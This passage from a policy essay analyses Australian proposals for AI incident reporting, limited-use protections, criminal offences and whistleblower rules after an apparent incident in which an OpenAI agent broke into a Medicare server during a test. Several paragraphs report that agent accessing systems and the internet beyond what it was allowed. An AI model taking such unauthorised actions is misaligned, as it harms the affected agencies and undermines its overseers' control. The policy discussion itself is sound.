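Australia has a precedent for shielding compulsory reports. When a business makes a mandatory report of a ransom payment, the Cyber Security Act restricts how the government may use the report and generally keeps it out of evidence against the business.

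Recommendation 4 of the Rapid Review, on encouraging reports, suggests protections "analogous to existing Limited Use protections" for disclosures by AI developers and others, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The wording doesn't settle whether a compulsory report would qualify. The analogy suggests the protections are for voluntary reports, but the recommendation directly follows one on mandatory reporting.

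According to Piper Alderman, the parliamentary committee's final report in November goes further than its October letter. The letter proposed protection for information that developers disclose voluntarily, while the report would protect information about potential unauthorised activity that companies must give to certain authorities.

| Rule or proposal | Voluntary reports | Compulsory reports |
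|---|---|---|
| Cyber Security Act, Part 4 (Coordinator) | Yes | No |
| Intelligence Services Act (Signals Directorate) | Yes | No |
| Cyber Security Act, Part 3 (ransom payments) | Not applicable | Yes |
| Rapid Review, Recommendation 4 | Probably | Unclear |
| Committee's letter, October 2026 | Yes | No |
| Committee's final report, November 2026 | Existing protection would continue | Yes |

The government's November announcement did not mention limited use. HeadTopics reports that companies that report on time are expected to receive some protection from penalties, but ministers have published no wording.

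Critics can object that such protection amounts to immunity, because a developer could run careless tests, file a notice after each break-in and never pay a fine. The committee replies that regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found.

This works well when the evidence is in several places. After a data breach at a bank, for example, a regulator can question customers, contractors and the bank's own staff. After an AI agent breaks into a server, most of the independent evidence is in the developer's log. The committee's reply is only convincing if the regulator can demand that log and can lawfully use the notice as its reason for doing so. The simplest rule would keep the notice itself out of any penalty case but leave the log available, so that a careless developer could still face a penalty for the break-in.

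That would weaken the protection for companies that report. If they expected to escape only half the penalty, the extra penalty for silence in the model would have to rise from A$30 million to A$130 million. Parliament can punish more reported incidents, but it would then need a larger penalty for silence to keep companies reporting.

Parliament needs to decide separately whether protected information can be used in claims for compensation. The existing rules generally prevent courts from admitting it in damages claims as well as penalty cases. If parliament copied them in full, a hospital suing over a server wrecked by an AI agent might be unable to use the developer's notice to the authorities. The committee's proposal, as Piper Alderman describes it, concerns only penalties, which seems fairer to victims.

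### Was the June entry a crime?

The closest federal offence is unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data under section 478.1 of the Criminal Code. Starting the agent might count as causing the access, because under the Code a person causes access if their conduct substantially contributes to it. The offence also requires that the person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, which is harder to show. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, expects this to be "very difficult" to prove against the company or a person when an agent does something its operator did not direct or foresee.

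Recklessness is easier to prove but is not enough for this offence. Under the Code, a person is reckless if he knows of a substantial risk and takes it without justification. One of OpenAI's internal teams had noticed disallowed internet access by its agents in late May, so a prosecutor could argue that the company was reckless in June. A more serious offence, with a maximum of ten years in prison, requires only recklessness about whether a modification will impair data or a computer. But the person must also know that the modification is unauthorised, and there is no sign that the agent's test file impaired anything.

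Under the Code, a court can also attribute intention or knowledge to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. No Australian court appears to have applied this rule to an AI agent, and a prosecutor would need evidence of the culture inside a laboratory in San Francisco.

No court has ruled on the matter, but on the public facts a conviction looks unlikely. HeadTopics makes the stronger claim that the agent broke no current law, whereas Hattie said he could not determine whether anyone had committed an offence. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* relays an ABC report that government sources thought a breach of Australian law unlikely, but they gave this preliminary view on the day the taskforce began work. Around the same time, Marles told reporters that the incident "definitely does raise questions about whether the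 law has been broken", according to ITPro.

The answer could also change if a developer learns that a test leads its agents to break into servers and repeats the test without new barriers. Its staff would then find it much harder to claim that they did not know what would happen.

### An offence of failing to prevent harm

Recommendation 8 of the Rapid Review asks the Attorney-General's Department to work with the federal police and other agencies to consider options for criminal law reform. Bot Mutiny quotes two of these options. The first is criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". The second is an offence for a developer whose model engages in "harmful conduct", if the company did not take "reasonable steps" to prevent the harm.

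The options would affect reporting differently. Criminal penalties for serious non-compliance could increase the penalty for silence by punishing companies that deliberately hide incidents. An offence of failing to prevent harm would increase the penalty for the incident itself. If that penalty were A$100 million instead of A$10 million, the extra penalty for silence would have to exceed A$1.94 billion to make reporting worthwhile without a shield. With a full shield, no extra penalty would be necessary. With a 5% chance of discovery, a heavier penalty for the incident encourages reporting only if the shield covers more than 95% of that penalty.

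The usual model for such an offence is section 7 of the UK's Bribery Act 2010. If an employee, agent or other associated person pays a bribe to win business for a company, the company is guilty even if no director knew. It can defend itself by proving that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery. Government guidance sets out six principles for these procedures, including risk assessment, staff training and regular review. The offence also applies to foreign companies that do part of their business in the UK. Australia introduced a similar offence for bribery of foreign officials in September 2024.

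This approach avoids most of Hattie's problem, because nobody has to prove what the company intended. But bribery is already a crime committed by a person, and an AI model cannot commit a crime, so drafters would have to define "harmful conduct" by what the model did, regardless of its intentions. If they required injury or financial loss, the offence would probably not cover the Medicare entry.

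The burden of proof is just as important. The Bribery Act requires the company to prove that its procedures were adequate. The wording of Recommendation 8 could require the prosecutor to prove that the company failed to take reasonable steps, which would be hard to do from Canberra when the records are in California. Edison notes in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* that the government has not yet defined how much a company must know, or how negligent it must be, to be liable.

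Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that preventing such hacks could be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet. In the Medicare run, the agent was supposed to find published statistics, so it needed some access, but OpenAI could have supplied saved copies of the relevant pages or limited the agent to approved requests. The company also ran the model without all the safeguards in its public products. A court might well decide that this fell short of reasonable steps, particularly after the warning signs in May. The court would still have to judge the company by what developers knew in June, and a published list of expected precautions would make that easier.

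Two British cases show that a company that reports itself can fare worse than one that doesn't. Skansen Interiors, a small London refurbishment company, discovered suspected bribes and reported them to the police, but was convicted in 2018 because a jury found its procedures inadequate. Rolls-Royce had not reported itself when investigators first approached it, but it then cooperated so extensively that a judge approved a 50% discount on its penalty in 2017. It paid about £497 million and avoided a conviction. The statute creating an Australian offence should give a clear benefit to companies that report promptly, so that they don't have to rely on a prosecutor's goodwill.

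Walsh also wants the people who run AI companies to face criminal liability, because he thinks it is almost impossible to fine these companies enough. An executive cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders, so personal liability might work where fines do not. It should apply to people who conceal an incident, not to an engineer whose test went wrong, who would otherwise have a strong reason to say nothing.

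### Evidence that reporting laws work

The best-known study is *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, published in 2011 by Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti. American states had passed laws requiring companies to tell people about data breaches, but in different years. The researchers compared reports of identity theft before and after each state's law, using states that had not yet passed one as a control group. Using federal data from 2002 to 2009, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

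That effect is real but small, and it supports AI incident reporting only indirectly. The laws may have worked because companies improved their security or because customers who received a letter cancelled their cards. A government agency that learns of a security flaw in its server can fix it, which is a more direct benefit than the study measured. The figures also rely on victims reporting identity theft, and many do not.

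Aviation offers better evidence about protecting people who report. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The American aviation regulator then set up a system for reporting such events, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the body that could punish them. In 1976 NASA took over the system and began removing names from reports before sharing them.

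A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days normally escapes a penalty, even if the regulator learns of the violation another way. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The system has received roughly two million reports, which shows that people will report when they trust the protection. The total does not show how many accidents the reports prevented, because aircraft and training improved over the same period.

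In 2001, Denmark began requiring pilots and air traffic controllers to report certain incidents, while keeping the reports confidential and protecting from punishment anyone who reported within 72 hours. Reports from controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Incidents themselves had not increased 60-fold, so controllers must previously have left most of them unreported. This is encouraging for the Australian committee's proposal, although companies worried about their share price may respond differently from controllers who fear for their jobs.

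There is hardly any evidence on compliance with the newer cyber and AI rules. Authorities can count the reports they receive, but to calculate a compliance rate they must also estimate how many incidents went unreported. California's SB 53 does not require the state to publish anonymised summaries of AI incident reports until 2027. In Europe, the dispute over OpenAI's report on Hugging Face is a single case, so it is weak evidence of how often developers comply.

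An Australian Home Affairs review conceded that compliance reporting takes scarce cyber staff away from responding to incidents, according to the blogger geomastery in *a harder target*. This account is second-hand and gives no figures, but the staffing concern is a plausible reason to keep the first report short.

Australia could measure what share of incidents developers report from the start of its scheme. Each year, the regulator could pick a random sample of developers' runs, have auditors search them for unauthorised access, and compare the results with the notices it received. If auditors found 20 reportable cases and the developers had reported 15 of them, the estimated reporting rate would be 75%.

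### Staff who speak out

By 12 August several people at OpenAI presumably knew about the Medicare entry. Any of them could have told the Australian government, but would have risked being fired and possibly sued. According to the Society for Computers & Law, former employees of AI companies described contractual restrictions and financial disincentives to the British committee. The committee lists weak protection for whistleblowers among its ten gaps. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose valuable shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped those terms after they became public in 2024.

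Existing protections fit a case like Medicare poorly. SB 53 protects employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. It would not cover an engineer who emailed the Australian government about a copied set of program files. The EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office accepts anonymous tips, but an Australian incident might not breach European law.

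Australia's Corporations Act protects people who report misconduct to certain regulators, and it can cover foreign companies. Parliament would have to add the new AI regulator to the list of recipients and state that staff abroad qualify. It could also make contract terms that forbid reporting to that regulator unenforceable in Australia. An Australian court could not realistically give an engineer in San Francisco her job back, but it could award her compensation and collect it from the company's Australian assets.

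The report would need only a date, the name of the affected agency and the number of the run for the regulator to demand the right log. The engineer would not have to copy files. Copying them might expose her to a claim for theft and could reveal an unrepaired flaw.

Rewards might persuade more people to report incidents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above US$1 million. If protection and rewards raised the chance of discovery from 5% to 25%, a far smaller penalty would be enough to deter silence. Rewards can also attract weak or malicious claims, so the regulator would need staff who can check tips against the logs.

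A whistleblower can only report what someone in the company has noticed. Everyone at OpenAI may have been unaware of the entry for the 54 days before its security team documented it.
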